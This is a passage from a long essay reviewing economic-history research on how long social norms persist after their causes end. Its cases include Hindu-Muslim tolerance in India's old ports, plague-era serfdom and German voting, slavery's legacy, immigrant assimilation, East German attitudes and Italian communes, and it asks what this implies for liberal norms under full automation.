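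The most important difference is who has to follow the norm. Millions of parents and spouses decide separately how to treat the women in their families, and each learned how at home. If a tenth of them abandon the norm, the other households carry on as before. A constitution can fail because one ruler and a few hundred officials stop obeying it, and they stand to gain far more from this than a father gains by preferring a son. An 80-year half-life for attitudes inside families is therefore weak evidence of how long such a small group would go on respecting everyone else's rights.

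## Tolerance, freedom and racial hierarchy after their economic causes ended

Political rights have more to do with whether a religious minority can live safely in a town, or whether farm workers dare to vote against their landlord, than with how parents treat their daughters. Researchers have measured outcomes like the first two in India, Germany and the American South, long after the conditions that may have shaped them had changed. Some of the norms they studied are liberal and others are illiberal, since incentives to exploit people can also have lasting effects.

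### Hindus and Muslims in India's old ports

From about the eighth century to the seventeenth, Muslim merchants dominated trade across the Indian Ocean. Their advantage came from the hajj, the yearly pilgrimage to Mecca, which created the largest textile market in the world in a city that non-Muslims could not enter. Hindus in Indian ports needed Muslims to reach these buyers. A mob could steal a trader's cloth but not his connections, and if he fled, the town lost his business. Any Muslim who could make the journey, including a recent convert, could enter the trade. Competition among them kept prices down, so local people shared in the gains and had less reason to resent a rich minority.

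European ships had broken the Muslim hold on this trade by the early eighteenth century. Jha (2013), in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, found that between 1850 and 1950 the old ports had about a fifth as many Hindu-Muslim riots as towns with similar geography and medieval history, and were about 25 percentage points less likely to have had any. They were also poorer and more religiously mixed, which usually goes with more violence.

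Continuing trade does not explain why the old ports had fewer riots. Silt from monsoon rains had cut 13 of them off from shipping by 1901, yet those towns were about as peaceful as the other old ports. Ports that were active in 1907 had no fewer riots than similar towns.

Muslim traders might have settled where people were already tolerant. Jha tried to rule this out by using natural inlets as an instrumental variable for medieval ports. Inlets sheltered ships from storms, so nearby towns were more likely to become ports, and Jha assumes that inlets had no other effect on later riots. The results point in the same direction as the main ones, but nearly all the estimates of the effect on whether a town had any riot are too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

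A simple count is less favorable to the theory. Of 53 towns that had a natural harbor but never became medieval ports, 9 had a riot between 1850 and 1950, compared with 6 of the 59 medieval ports. The harbor towns had 49 riots and the ports only 8, but Jha's summary figures imply that a single harbor town had about 40 of those 49. The count doesn't adjust for other differences between the towns, and riots in small places often went unrecorded. Jha's main estimates avoid some of the recording problem by using 248 better-documented towns. Still, the case for a lasting effect depends heavily on the statistical controls.

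The ports' advantage shrank after 1950. In a larger sample of Indian towns, ports had 89% fewer riots than similar towns from 1850 to 1950, and 61% fewer from 1950 to 1995. If the advantage declined steadily between the midpoints of those periods, its half-life was about 130 years, but the decline was probably not steady. The advantage can never have exceeded 100%, so it fell by at most 11 points in the two centuries before 1900 and then by 28 points in about 70 years.

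Jha attributes part of this change to Partition in 1947, when India and Pakistan separated and 17.9 million people had to migrate. Towns that drove out their Muslims had fewer left to attack, which would narrow the gap even if the ports stayed as tolerant as before. But the ports had more riots after independence than before, so some of the narrowing seems to be a real decline in tolerance.

### New reasons for an old tolerance

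Surat and Ahmadabad are less than 140 miles apart, and about one in eight people in each is Muslim. Surat was a medieval port, and newspapers have called it an oasis of peace. Ahmadabad was a royal capital where Hindu and Muslim craftsmen competed for the court's business. Its people lived in 356 walled enclosures and barred the gates at night. In the 2002 riots, Ahmadabad had 24 days of violence and more than 324 deaths.

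One difference is Surat's Bohras, a Muslim community whose Hindu ancestors converted in the eleventh century and whose name comes from a Gujarati verb meaning "to trade." Their religious leader appoints an official to run each local community hall, which organizes charity and disaster relief, some of it for people of other faiths. The leadership also influences what work Bohras do. One man told the ethnographer Jonah Blank that his brother, who ran a failing hardware store in Mombasa, had asked the leader for permission to sell food instead. The leader told him to stay in hardware, and he did. Many caste Hindus avoid the hardware trade, so Bohras who work in it provide a service without competing with their neighbors.

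The Bohras are unusually well organized, but Jha found a similar pattern in a 2005 survey of 14,820 urban households. In districts whose main town was a medieval port, Muslims were about 18% of the population and nearly 40% of small traders. In other urban areas they were more often craftsmen and laborers. The share of Muslims who reported a lot of conflict in their neighborhood was about 7 percentage points lower in the port districts than in other urban areas.

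Tolerance in the ports outlasted the hajj trade, but it still had economic reasons behind it. After the trade ended, Hindus and Muslims found other ways to be useful to each other, with help from organizations that had grown up around the old trade. This is encouraging for a society that loses one kind of work, but much less so for a society under full automation, where people would struggle to find any new service that a machine could not provide more cheaply.

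These local arrangements mattered most where governments had little reason to protect Muslims. For each additional century that Muslims had ruled a port in the Middle Ages, its chance of a riot between 1850 and 1950 was about 8 percentage points higher. Jha argues that this is because traders without a friendly ruler had to build stronger ties with their neighbors.

A rival account of the 2002 violence in Gujarat, the state that contains both cities, concentrates on current politics rather than medieval trade. In *The Political Logic of Ethnic Violence*, Dhattiwala and Biggs compared 216 towns and rural areas and found that killings were most likely where the Hindu nationalist BJP faced the closest electoral competition, less likely where the party was weak, and least likely where it was strong.

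Jha accepts that elections matter but finds that history affected how voters responded. Gujarat's old ports were 25 percentage points less likely than similar towns to have a riot in 2002. At the next election the BJP, which ran the state government, gained votes across Gujarat but lost 6.8 points in the ports relative to other towns in the same districts. Both accounts can be right if parties encourage violence where it wins votes, and violence loses votes where local people are tolerant. Tolerance would then protect a minority partly through elections, and would protect it less under a government that did not need votes.

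### The Black Death and German voters

Muslims in the Indian ports were valuable for their connections, whereas the Black Death made ordinary labor valuable. It killed 30% to 60% of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351 but left the land intact, so the survivors' work was worth much more. Lords could respond by offering better terms or by using more force, the choice Domar described.

Two political scientists argue that whether serfdom survived the plague in German-speaking lands depended on how many workers died. Lords could keep wages down only if they agreed not to hire one another's serfs. Where so few workers were left that crops might go unharvested, any lord could gain a lot by breaking the agreement, and it collapsed. Where the plague was mild, the agreement held, and serfdom survived or grew harsher. Regions that lost serfdom early then developed smaller farms, more varied work and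 some local self-government, and people there became less used to following a lord's lead in politics.

To test this, the two researchers gave each place a score for its exposure to the plague:

score = Σ *m*ⱼ(1 − *d*ⱼ)ᵏ

Here *m*ⱼ is the share of people who died in outbreak *j*, *d*ⱼ is the distance to that outbreak on a scale from 0 to 1, and *k* sets how quickly an outbreak's effect on the score shrinks with distance. If *k* is 3, an outbreak that killed half a town adds 0.5 to that town's score, 0.26 to the score of a town at a distance of 0.2, and 0.06 to that of a town at a distance of 0.5. The score includes nearby outbreaks because, if only one town was hit, workers from the healthy region around it could soon have replaced those who died.

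They then compared these scores with election results. The Conservative Party of 1871 defended the landed nobility's privileges and rejected popular democracy, and the Nazis were also openly hostile to democracy. The table shows how much lower each party's vote was where exposure was one standard deviation higher. The ranges cover different values of *k*, with and without controls for geography and medieval trade.

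| Election | Party | Fall in vote share | Fall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1871 | Conservative | 10.6 to 14.1 points | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| 1930 | Nazi | 1.7 to 2.8 points | 0.16 to 0.26 |
| July 1932 | Nazi | 3.4 to 8.8 points | 0.23 to 0.60 |

The last of these elections came nearly six centuries after the plague, but the differences in working life that the plague may have caused long outlasted it. Wages in Western Europe stayed high for about 250 years. In eastern Prussia, many peasants still owed labor services well into the nineteenth century, and in 1816 the areas that had mostly escaped the plague still had more large estates and more farm servants. A voter in such a district in 1871 might have had parents who grew up owing those services. Landowners also used intimidation to help the Conservatives win, and he might have worked for one who could punish him for his vote.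 The Conservative vote therefore reflects the landowners' power at the time as well as any inherited deference.

The elections of 1930 and 1932 are better evidence of persistence, because industrialization, a world war and a revolution had disrupted the old order by then. But they are not enough to estimate a half-life, because the Nazis and the old Conservatives attracted voters for different reasons, and the gap in the Nazi vote grew between the two elections.

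Evidence from soon after the plague supports part of the theory. Among 325 towns, those more exposed to it were more likely to introduce elections for mayors, councils or other local offices between 1300 and 1500, though usually only male property owners voted. Some of these estimates lost statistical significance with more controls and fewer towns.

The main difficulty is that the plague was generally worse in western Germany than in the east, and the two regions differed in other ways. Dittmar and Bosshart, in *Political Competition and Economic Divergence*, find that eastern and western German cities were similarly developed before the plague, although the west was already more politically fragmented. Afterward, construction and manufacturing in the east fell by a third relative to the west and to earlier trends, and local self-government advanced only in the west. They attribute the divergence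 to regional politics. On this reading, scarce labor gave workers an opportunity everywhere, but whether they could use it depended on political competition.

The two explanations are hard to separate because the regions with the most deaths also tended to have the most divided rulers. Under either explanation, the gains that lasted were elected offices and more equal landholding. Higher wages in 1360 would not, on their own, have influenced voters in 1871.

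### Slavery's legacy in the American South

The American South shows what happened to one norm that served a need for coerced labor. In 1860, about 4 million people there, 32% of the population, were enslaved. In *The Political Legacy of American Slavery*, Acharya, Blackwell and Sen matched the enslaved share of each county's 1860 population to surveys of more than 40,000 white southerners conducted between 2006 and 2011.

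Researchers compared counties in the same state that had been similar in wealth, farming and transport in 1860. Where the enslaved share of the population had been 20 percentage points higher, white people were a little over 2 percentage points less likely to identify as Democrats and 3 percentage points less likely to support affirmative action. They also agreed slightly more with statements expressing racial resentment. These gaps are small, at about a tenth of a standard deviation. In a smaller set of surveys from 1984 to 1998, white people rated their warmth toward white and Black people on a 100-point scale. Their preference for white people was 7 points larger where the enslaved share had been 20 percentage points higher.

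Planters took enslaved workers to land that suited cotton, so Acharya and colleagues used that suitability as an instrumental variable for slavery. Their estimates for party and affirmative action were about twice as large as those made without it. Outside the South, where slavery had been illegal, land better suited to cotton had either little connection with political attitudes or the opposite of the connection in the South. This is evidence against the possibility that suitable land made counties more conservative by making them more rural, rather than through slavery.

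Political scientists have usually explained these counties' conservatism mostly by present-day conditions. According to the theory of racial threat, white people become more hostile to Black people when they live among many of them, and the counties that had the most slavery still have the largest Black populations. But when Acharya and colleagues adjusted for the Black share of the population in 2000, the estimated effects of slavery hardly changed. They also checked whether hostile white people had moved into these counties or tolerant ones had left. White people who moved to or from high-slavery counties between 1935 and 1940 were similar to other white migrants, though the data cover only five years and the census did not ask about attitudes.

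Slavery ended in 1865, about 140 years before the main surveys, but the attitudes may owe more to what happened afterward. Before the Civil War, counties with many enslaved people voted much like other southern counties in presidential elections. Their votes diverged after Reconstruction, the postwar period when Black men first voted in large numbers. The gap peaked around the time southern states finished excluding Black voters through poll taxes and literacy tests. Part of the gap's growth was automatic, because Black men had mostly voted Republican, and excluding them raised the Democratic share most where they were most numerous. Acharya and colleagues also warn that the prewar parties kept slavery out of national contests, so similar votes may have hidden different attitudes.

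Emancipation gave planters new reasons to encourage racial hostility. They now had to pay their workers, who were free to leave, and in some places Black people outnumbered white people by nine to one. The Ku Klux Klan used terror to keep Black workers on the plantations and in the cotton fields. Planters' need for cheap labor therefore continued to support the racial hierarchy long after slavery ended.

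### When tractors replaced field hands

The need for cheap farm labor weakened as farms mechanized, starting in the 1930s. Some counties adopted tractors earlier than others, and this difference is the closest historical test of what automation does to a norm based on labor. If the need for cheap labor was still renewing white attitudes, slavery's effect on them should have faded more where farms mechanized earlier, whereas the timing should have made no difference if those attitudes had lost all connection with the old economy. Acharya and colleagues found that slavery's effect had weakened most in the areas that first adopted labor-saving technology such as tractors.

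The norm decayed when machines removed its economic purpose, and it had weakened visibly more in places that mechanized a few decades earlier. But its effects were still detectable across the South some 70 years after mechanization began. Its persistence appears half as long when measured from the 1930s instead of 1865.

However, landowners had more reason to buy tractors where fields were flat, credit was cheap or workers were already leaving, and any of these could have affected attitudes directly. Racial hierarchy also came under pressure from outside the region in these decades, through federal courts, the civil rights movement and the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Early mechanization may have made local white people quicker to accept changes that others forced on them, so the comparison cannot show how fast the norm would have faded without that pressure.

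The boll weevil, a beetle that eats cotton, provides a second test, in which landowners had less choice. It crossed from Mexico into Texas in about 1892 and spread across the South over the next 30 years. *The Impact of the Boll Weevil, 1892-1932*, by Rhode, Lange and Olmstead, found that it severely damaged cotton production, and that the damage took up to five years to reach its full extent and was still present in 1932. According to *When Coercive Economies Fail* (Feigenbaum, Mazumder and Smith, 2020), the affected counties had fewer lynchings, less Klan activity and more non-white registered voters, and they built fewer Confederate monuments.

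Historians disagree about how much the beetle changed. *The South's Greatest Enemy?* (Giesen 2004) concluded that it had no major lasting effect on the region's economy or society, despite the fear it caused. Both findings can be true if the beetle made some counties less violent than others but left the southern system as a whole in place.

Feigenbaum and colleagues attribute the fall in repression to Black workers leaving for places where they could earn a living. The counties they left became less coercive. These workers had power because they could take their labor to another employer. Under full automation, workers would lack that power because no other place would need their labor.

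The economic historians Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie argue that southern landowners used their influence in Congress to block federal welfare programs until mechanization meant they no longer wanted a pool of cheap field labor. This suggests that elites who no longer need workers may stop obstructing help for them. But workers can also be worse off when they are less needed. Muller and Schrage, in *The Political Economy of Incarceration in the Cotton South, 1910–1925*, describe a large body of sociological theory that connects rising imprisonment with falling demand for labor, though they add that earlier research had seldom shown that one caused the other.

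The norm that faded in the tractor counties had held workers down, so they benefited from its decline. Its decline is evidence that norms based on labor incentives weaken within decades of mechanization, and liberal norms with the same basis might too. Liberal norms might even fade faster, because powerful people would gain by dropping them, whereas white southerners had little to gain materially by giving up a prejudice that was no longer useful.

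### Antisemitism in German towns

Hatred of Jews in German towns seems to have lasted even longer, though it had no steady economic purpose. As the Black Death spread between 1348 and 1350, people in many of these towns blamed Jews for it and massacred them, while other towns spared their Jewish communities. Some of the attackers owed money to Jewish lenders, but those debts ended with the massacres.

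In *Persecution Perpetuated*, Voigtländer and Voth (2011) found that violence against Jews in the 1920s was more likely in the towns with massacres, and that these towns gave more votes to the Nazi Party. After 1933 they deported more of their Jews, and their residents were more likely to attack synagogues in 1938 and wrote more anti-Jewish letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. Because such different measures agree, the pattern is unlikely to come from a flaw in one set of records. Voigtländer and Voth also report that neither political extremism nor a general tolerance of violence explains it.

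The plague appears to have affected later German politics in two opposite ways. Regions where it killed more people gave the Nazis fewer votes, whereas towns that responded to it with massacres gave them more. Both results can be true because the number of deaths and the choice of a scapegoat are different things, but either result alone would give a misleading picture of the plague's political effects.

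A massacre is also an imperfect measure of what people believed in 1349, because it depended on whether the town's rulers were willing and able to protect Jews as well as on how much their neighbors hated them. If some towns had weak or hostile authorities for centuries, that may explain part of the continuity.

A norm can predict behavior 600 years later even if most of it has faded. With a half-life of 100 years, less than 2% of an original gap would remain after six centuries. For a tenth to remain from 1349 to the late 1920s, the half-life would have to be about 175 years, which is still far longer than the few decades in which mechanization seems to have weakened racial hostility in the South.

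The link was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration. Immigrants bring attitudes from elsewhere and have no local tradition to pass on, so the old norm becomes less common in a city that grows mainly through immigration, even if no family changes its mind. Trade gives people a reason to drop a prejudice that loses them customers. A liberal town might become less liberal in the same two ways, through immigration from illiberal places or because intolerance became profitable.

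### Organizations, laws and families

The ports had the most visible means of keeping a norm alive, because people there could join merchant associations, charities and community halls that gave Hindus and Muslims practical reasons to keep the peace. In 2005, households in the port districts were still about 9 percentage points more likely to belong to a business group or trade union. An organization can adapt a norm to new conditions more easily than a family tradition can, though it needs members who have something to offer one another. The Bohra leadership adapted by steering its members into trades that suited their neighbors.

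In Germany, property and local government probably did more than teaching to sustain liberal norms. A family with its own farm could ignore a landlord's advice whether or not anyone remembered serfdom, and elected town councils gave each generation practice in choosing its leaders. Germany was also divided into hundreds of small states until the nineteenth century, so no central ruler could abolish all these arrangements at once. Modern governments are much more centralized, and a national government that turned against elected councils could remove most of them at the same time.

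Until the 1960s, southern states enforced racial hierarchy through segregation laws and voting restrictions. The attitudes behind these laws outlasted them, which suggests that parents passed their views on to their children. Acharya and colleagues found a strong correlation between the racial attitudes of southern parents and those of their children. But parents and children usually also share a neighborhood, church and social class, so the correlation overstates how much parents teach deliberately.

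Families and neighbors are also the most likely to have passed down antisemitism, because no law or organization lasted continuously from 1349 to the 1920s. Many German towns expelled their Jews in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, so for generations people must have learned the prejudice without knowing any Jews. Voigtländer and Voth point out that after 1945, the flight of millions of Germans from the east should have broken many local traditions, and that hatred of Jews went from official policy to taboo.

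An attitude like this can persist for centuries with little effect, then matter a great deal when a government decides to use it. Some towns were already antisemitic before the Nazis took power, but the deportations required a state to order them. Families could preserve a belief in equal rights in the same way. That belief would help a government that wanted to restore those rights, but it would do little to protect people from a government that did not.

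## How fast attitudes fade among immigrants and East Germans

Forecasting how long norms will last requires knowing how much of an attitude disappears in each generation, which comparisons made centuries later rarely show. The best measurements come from immigrants to the United States and their descendants, and from East Germans, who became citizens of a united Germany in 1990. Both groups' surroundings changed abruptly, and researchers have surveyed them repeatedly, so they can see how quickly each group's attitudes approached those of the people around them.

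### What immigrants' daughters inherit

The second-generation design, which the plough study used, separates inherited beliefs from surroundings by comparing people who grew up in one country but whose parents came from different ones. Fernández and Fogli (2009), in *Culture*, applied it to 6,774 married women aged 30 to 40 in the 1970 US census, all born in the United States to foreign-born fathers. In simplified form, they estimated

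hours worked = *a* + *bW* + controls.

Here *W* is the percentage of women in the labor force in the father's country in 1950. The controls include the age and education of the woman and her husband, and the city where she lived. The estimate of *b* was 0.072, so women whose fathers came from countries where female participation was 10 percentage points higher worked about 0.7 hours more a week. In a similar equation for family size, each extra child per woman in the father's country was associated with 0.22 more children for the daughter.

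The design assumes that parents pass on beliefs rather than something else, such as skills or useful contacts. In an earlier version of the paper, Fernández and Fogli (2005) judged both alternatives unlikely. They also found that ancestry mattered more where members of an ethnic group tended to live in the same neighborhoods.

The assumption that emigrants were typical of the country they left is harder to defend. A woman who resents how her country treats working mothers has an extra reason to leave, and she may raise her daughters differently from how her sisters who stayed raise theirs. The old norm would then seem to have faded in one generation, even though her family never held it. A religious minority that emigrated to protect its customs would instead make norms seem to fade more slowly than they do. Comparing daughters with immigrants of their parents' generation, rather than with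 people who stayed behind, reduces the problem but still cannot show how fast the norm would have faded at home.

Blau (2015), in *Immigrants and Gender Roles*, found that gender roles in the source country influenced how much immigrant women and their daughters worked. But the gap in work between immigrant and native-born women narrowed the longer the immigrants stayed, and the next generation came considerably closer to native levels of schooling, fertility and work.

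### A finding that depended on the sample

Gay (2023), in *Culture*, counts 138 studies that have used Fernández and Fogli's approach. Gay repeated their analysis on the same data and got nearly the same results. But in two other samples of the same size, which the Census Bureau had drawn from the same population, the effect on working hours was less than half as large and too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

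In the three samples combined, which cover 20,266 women, women worked about 27 more minutes a week for every 10 percentage points of additional female labor force participation in their father's country. Gay also drew 1,000 random samples of roughly the original size from the combined data. Only 53% showed a significant effect, even by a lenient standard, and the original sample's estimate was among the highest. Fernández and Fogli seem to have drawn an unusually favorable sample by chance. The result for family size held in every sample, though it shrank from 0.22 to 0.18 in the combined data.

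If 0.18 were the share of a gap in family size that survives one generation, the gap's half-life would be only about ten years. That is probably too short, because a national average is a poor measure of how many children a particular family wanted, and this makes inheritance look weaker than it is.

### Four generations of Americans

*Culture* (Giavazzi, Petkov and Schiantarelli, 2019) follows 24 attitudes beyond the second generation, using interviews from 1978 to 2014 with Americans of British, German, Irish, Italian, Mexican, Polish and Scandinavian descent. No survey has tracked the same families for a century, so the paper constructs artificial families. The first generation is immigrants born from 1892 to 1941, the second is immigrants' children born from 1917 to 1941, the third is grandchildren born from 1942 to 1966, and the fourth is later descendants born from 1967 on.

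They defined the American norm as the average attitude of people of European descent whose families had been in the country for at least four generations. After adjusting for factors like income, education and religion, they checked whether each group's distance from this norm had at least halved. The table shows how often this happened, averaged over the attitudes of each kind.

| Kind of attitude | Gap at least halved by the second generation | Gap at least halved by the fourth generation |
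|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 33% | 81% |
| Family | 43% | 67% |
| Gender roles | 43% | 64% |
| Religion | 46% | 60% |
| Abortion | 50% | 57% |
| Whether success comes from work or luck | 57% | 57% |
| Sexual behavior | 43% | 43% |
| Government and politics | 43% | 38% |

Some attitudes within these categories changed faster than others:

- **Faster:** whether people are trustworthy, fair and helpful; how easy divorce should be; and whether a working mother can have a warm relationship with her children.
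- **In between:** whether women are suited to politics, whether the government should reduce income differences, and how often people pray or attend services.
- **Slower:** whether the government should help the poor, general political views, premarital and same-sex relationships, and abortion for any reason.

Five of the seven immigrant groups had halved their gap in trust by the fourth generation, all except the Italians and Mexicans. Only one had done so by the second, so a study that stopped with immigrants' children would have found that trust hardly changes.

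The ranking in the table is uncertain because it rests on only seven groups. Each group counts for 14 percentage points, so the results for attitudes to working mothers (71%) and to women in politics (57%) differ by a single group. The first-generation samples are also very small, with 19 Irish and 22 Scandinavian immigrants for the trust question. A few unusual people could make an initial gap look too large, and it would then appear to close when the next generation gave more typical answers.

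The slow change in general political views may be mostly an artifact of small starting gaps. Six of the seven groups started close to the American norm, the Germans almost exactly on it, so they had little gap to close. The Mexicans, the only group that started far from the norm, closed at least half of their gap. Giavazzi and colleagues tried counting some groups that started near the norm as already converged, and the ranking stayed broadly similar. But *Culture*, an earlier version by Giavazzi, Schiantarelli and Petkov that covered only European immigrants, listed attitudes toward redistribution and premarital sex among those that changed quickly. The finding that trust usually changes, but takes more than one generation, is more dependable than any claim about which political attitudes last longest. None of the 24 questions was about elections, courts or equal legal standing.

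Giavazzi and colleagues also used similar questions from European and world surveys to measure how closely each generation's attitudes followed those in the ancestral country. For trust, the link fell from 0.39 in the first generation to 0.34, 0.26 and 0.22 in the next three. For prayer, it fell from 0.39 to 0.04. Trust therefore looks more persistent than religion on this measure, but less persistent when measured by the remaining gap with other Americans. The two results are compatible because a small remaining gap may still follow ancestry closely, and a group can stop resembling its ancestral country without coming to resemble other Americans.

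Marriage between groups complicates both measures. Only half of the people interviewed named a single ancestry. The rest chose the country they felt closest to, if they could identify one. If a trusting Scandinavian marries a distrustful Italian and their children's level of trust is halfway between theirs, the gap between the two groups shrinks even though neither parent abandoned a norm.

### East Germans and the role of the state

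From 1945 to 1990, East Germans lived under a communist government that provided for them extensively and controlled most of the economy. In *Good Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005) found that East Germans still wanted more from the state than West Germans did after reunification, even after accounting for their economic circumstances. The difference was greatest among older people, who had lived under communism longer. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that the two populations' views on the role of the state would fully converge in one to two generations.

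They based this on surveys from 1997 and 2002, which asked who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people in need of care. In 1997, East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than West Germans to say that this was only or mostly the state's job. On support for the sick, the gap fell from 17.8 points in 1997 to 11.3 in 2002.

The gap then fell by only another 1.5 points by 2017, when the same survey repeated the questions. At that pace it would take 98 more years to close, and the gap on people in need of care would take 208. The gap in opinions on the unemployed, however, had nearly closed by 2017.

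Adults seem to have changed their views mostly in the early years. Among 2,327 people who answered in all three years, the gap in views on the unemployed shrank by half a point between 2002 and 2017, compared with 6.8 points in the full sample. Most of the later change came from younger people replacing older ones.

Some of the difference persists even after generational replacement. Germans born in the 1990s never lived under communism, but those with a parent from the East were more likely to want the state to support families. There was weaker evidence that they were also more likely to want state support for the old. Being born in the East rather than the West made no clear difference. This suggests that the attitudes came from parents rather than neighbors or schools, although the sample was under 900 people and having an Eastern parent had no clear effect on answers to the other three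 questions.

West Germans became more favorable to state support on all five questions between 1997 and 2017, which closed part of the gap with East Germans. A half-life calculated from the gap therefore overstates how quickly East Germans gave up their old views.

The gap also reflects current conditions. Unemployment was higher in the East, and people in places with high unemployment want more help from the state. Adjusting for unemployment reduces the original gap by roughly a quarter to a third. After the adjustment, the gap grew slightly between 2002 and 2017 on every question except the one about the unemployed. Other economists object that the two regions differed before Germany was divided, and that the people who left the East before 1961 were not typical. Neither point easily explains why the gap was larger among people who had spent more years under communism.

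Broader political differences have also lasted. DIW Berlin's *25 years of German Unity* (2015) found that attitudes to the welfare state were converging, but that party loyalties and turnout still differed. Fremerey and Gerards Iglesias's *35 years without borders* (2025) reported much stronger support for the far-right AfD in the East than in the West. The broadcaster DW's *Where does Germany stand 35 years after reunification?* (2025) described a wide gap even among young people who have only known a united country.

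These recent gaps are weak evidence that communist-era attitudes survive, because they partly reflect new grievances. AlphaGalileo's *Criticism of German Reunification Has Shifted Politically* describes Noah Schulz and Conrad Ziller's study of surveys from 1991 to 2023. In the 1990s, East Germans who were unhappy with reunification were mostly on the left and concerned about inequality. Now they are more often on the right.

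A difference more relevant to liberal norms is that mothers in the East are still considerably more likely to work than mothers in the West, according to the University of Passau's *Study on differences in attitude between East Germans and West Germans*. Earlier research partly attributed the different roles to the two former regimes, so a norm that gave women more independence has outlasted the government that promoted it. But women in the East are still paid to work, as they were in China's old weaving counties, so this doesn't show whether the norm would survive without that incentive.

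### The rates as half-lives

The studies did not publish half-lives, so those in the last column below were calculated from their figures with the earlier formulas, assuming 25 years per generation.

| Attitude | Published figures | Half-life (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, immigrants' descendants | Link with ancestral country fell from 0.39 to 0.22 in three generations | 91 years |
| Working mothers, immigrants' descendants | Same link fell from 0.21 to 0.02, or from 0.18 to 0.10 | 22 or 88 years |
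| State support for the sick, East Germans, 1997–2002 | Gap fell from 17.8 to 11.3 points | 8 years |
| State support for the sick, East Germans, 2002–2017 | Gap fell from 11.3 to 9.8 points | 73 years |
| State support for the unemployed, East Germans, 1997–2017 | Gap of 15 to 18 points fell by 11.5 | 9 to 13 years |
| Role of the state, East Germans, original forecast | Complete agreement in one to two generations | 12 to 25 years |

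Both figures for working mothers are based on the same Americans. The shorter one comes from comparing them with people in the ancestral country who belong to the first immigrants' generation, and the longer one from comparing them with people there of their own age. This choice alone changes the result fourfold, so such estimates are rough. The figure for trust is also imprecise, because chance could account for much of the decline in the link. The last row assumes that the gap closes by the same amount each year, so half of it would be gone halfway through the period.

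The two rows on support for the sick matter most for forecasting. The gap was still nearly 10 points in 2017, whereas it would have been about 3 points if it had kept shrinking at its 1997 to 2002 rate. A norm could similarly weaken quickly in the first years after the labor incentive ended and then level off, so the early decline would be a poor guide to how much eventually remained.

### A society with no majority to join

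Immigrants' children have a reason to change that would be missing at first in a whole society that lost an incentive. In Giavazzi and colleagues' model, a child chooses between the family's norm and the majority's. Let *q* be the share of people who hold the family's norm, *M* what the child loses in dealings with the majority by keeping it, and *m* what the child loses in dealings with the minority by dropping it. Dropping the norm also has a personal cost, *c*, which is larger if the parents worked hard to teach it. The child switches when

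(1 − *q*)*M* − *qm* > *c*.

Suppose *M* is 5, *m* is 2 and *c* is 3. If 10% of people hold the family's norm, the left side is 4.3, and the child switches. If half of them hold it, the left side is 1.5, and the child keeps it. Giavazzi and colleagues designed the model for minorities, but the same formula can describe a country where everyone holds the old norm. The left side is then −2, so a person who dropped the norm would be worse off even if *c* were 0. The pressure that makes immigrants assimilate would help preserve a norm that everyone shares.

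The evidence on neighborhoods fits this. It includes Fernández and Fogli's finding about ethnic clustering, and Giavazzi and colleagues found that fewer attitudes had converged in groups that lived more separately from other Americans, though a comparison of seven groups is only suggestive. East Germans also joined a larger population with its own parties, employers and laws. Giavazzi and colleagues decline to say whether a whole country's culture would respond to new incentives the way immigrants' attitudes did.

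The half-lives in the table are therefore probably too short for public attitudes in a country where nearly everyone supports liberal norms and only the labor incentive has gone. The model is less reassuring if *q* measures dealings instead of people. Someone who depends on one government or a few owners for income may gain more by matching the norms of that government or those owners than by matching the neighbors', even if most neighbors still believe in equal rights.

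## What past institutions and democratic experience leave behind

Immigrants' children and East Germans each adjusted to a larger population with different norms. A country that has governed itself for generations may instead keep its norms by practicing them. People who have sat on a jury or voted out a bad mayor know how to do it and have seen it work. If that experience leads them to defend their institutions, liberal norms could outlast the labor incentive even without a new economic reason to keep them. But people who can rely on courts and police may also feel less need to teach their children honesty, and lawful government would then weaken the habits it depends on.

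### Italian towns that governed themselves

As the Holy Roman Empire lost control of northern Italy in the eleventh and twelfth centuries, leading citizens in some towns swore to help one another and solve common problems. These pacts grew into communes, towns with their own consuls, courts and soldiers. They made laws in the name of the people, and citizens could challenge officials in court. The communes stayed independent for 195 years on average. Many then came under a lord who ruled for life, and others fell to a stronger neighbor.

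In *Long-Term Persistence*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales looked for traces of this experience in about 5,400 northern towns, just over 1% of which had been communes in the twelfth century. They measured civic capital, the shared beliefs and values that help people cooperate for the common good instead of leaving the effort to others. After controlling for geography, population and inequality, they found that former communes had nearly two more nonprofit organizations per 1,000 people than other towns, compared with an average of 6.4. Former communes were also about 41 percentage points more likely to have an organ donation society, and their pupils cheated less on a national mathematics test.

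Most communes were large towns, so comparing them with thousands of villages may exaggerate their legacy. Among the 400 largest towns, the difference shrank to 1.1 nonprofits per 1,000 people and 13 points for organ donation. These estimates are probably fairer, and the differences are still substantial after more than five centuries.

One of the measures is closer to defending people's rights than running a charity is. After the Second World War, Italy awarded medals to 20 northern towns for heroism in resisting the Nazis and Fascists. Former communes were about 24 percentage points more likely to have received a medal. The estimate fell to 16 points and became only marginally significant when Guiso and colleagues left out provincial capitals, which include two thirds of the old communes.

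Towns that were already cooperative may have found it easier to become communes. Guiso and colleagues checked this by using bishops as an instrumental variable. A bishop could guarantee a pact by threatening to deny communion to anyone who broke it, and towns that had a bishop by the year 1000 more often became communes. Bishops could not have had this effect in the South, where strong Norman kings prevented communes from forming. Northern towns with an early bishop now have 1.6 more nonprofits per 1,000 people than other northern towns, but southern towns with one have no clear advantage. Northern towns that got a bishop only after 1400 have fewer nonprofits than others.

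This is good evidence that bishops alone did not create the difference. It is weaker for organ donation, because southern towns with an early bishop were also 19 points more likely to have a donation society, compared with 47 points in the North. So some of the northern difference on that measure may have nothing to do with self-government.

### How much experience a town needed

If self-government builds civic habits, towns that were independent for longer should have stronger ones. But an additional century of independence raised the number of nonprofits by only 2.3%, far less than the difference between towns that had been communes and towns that never were. Guiso and colleagues point out that historians often disagree about when independence began, and that errors in these dates would make the effect look too small. If such errors don't explain the result, either a fairly short period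 of independence was enough to build these habits or something else about these towns explains most of the difference.

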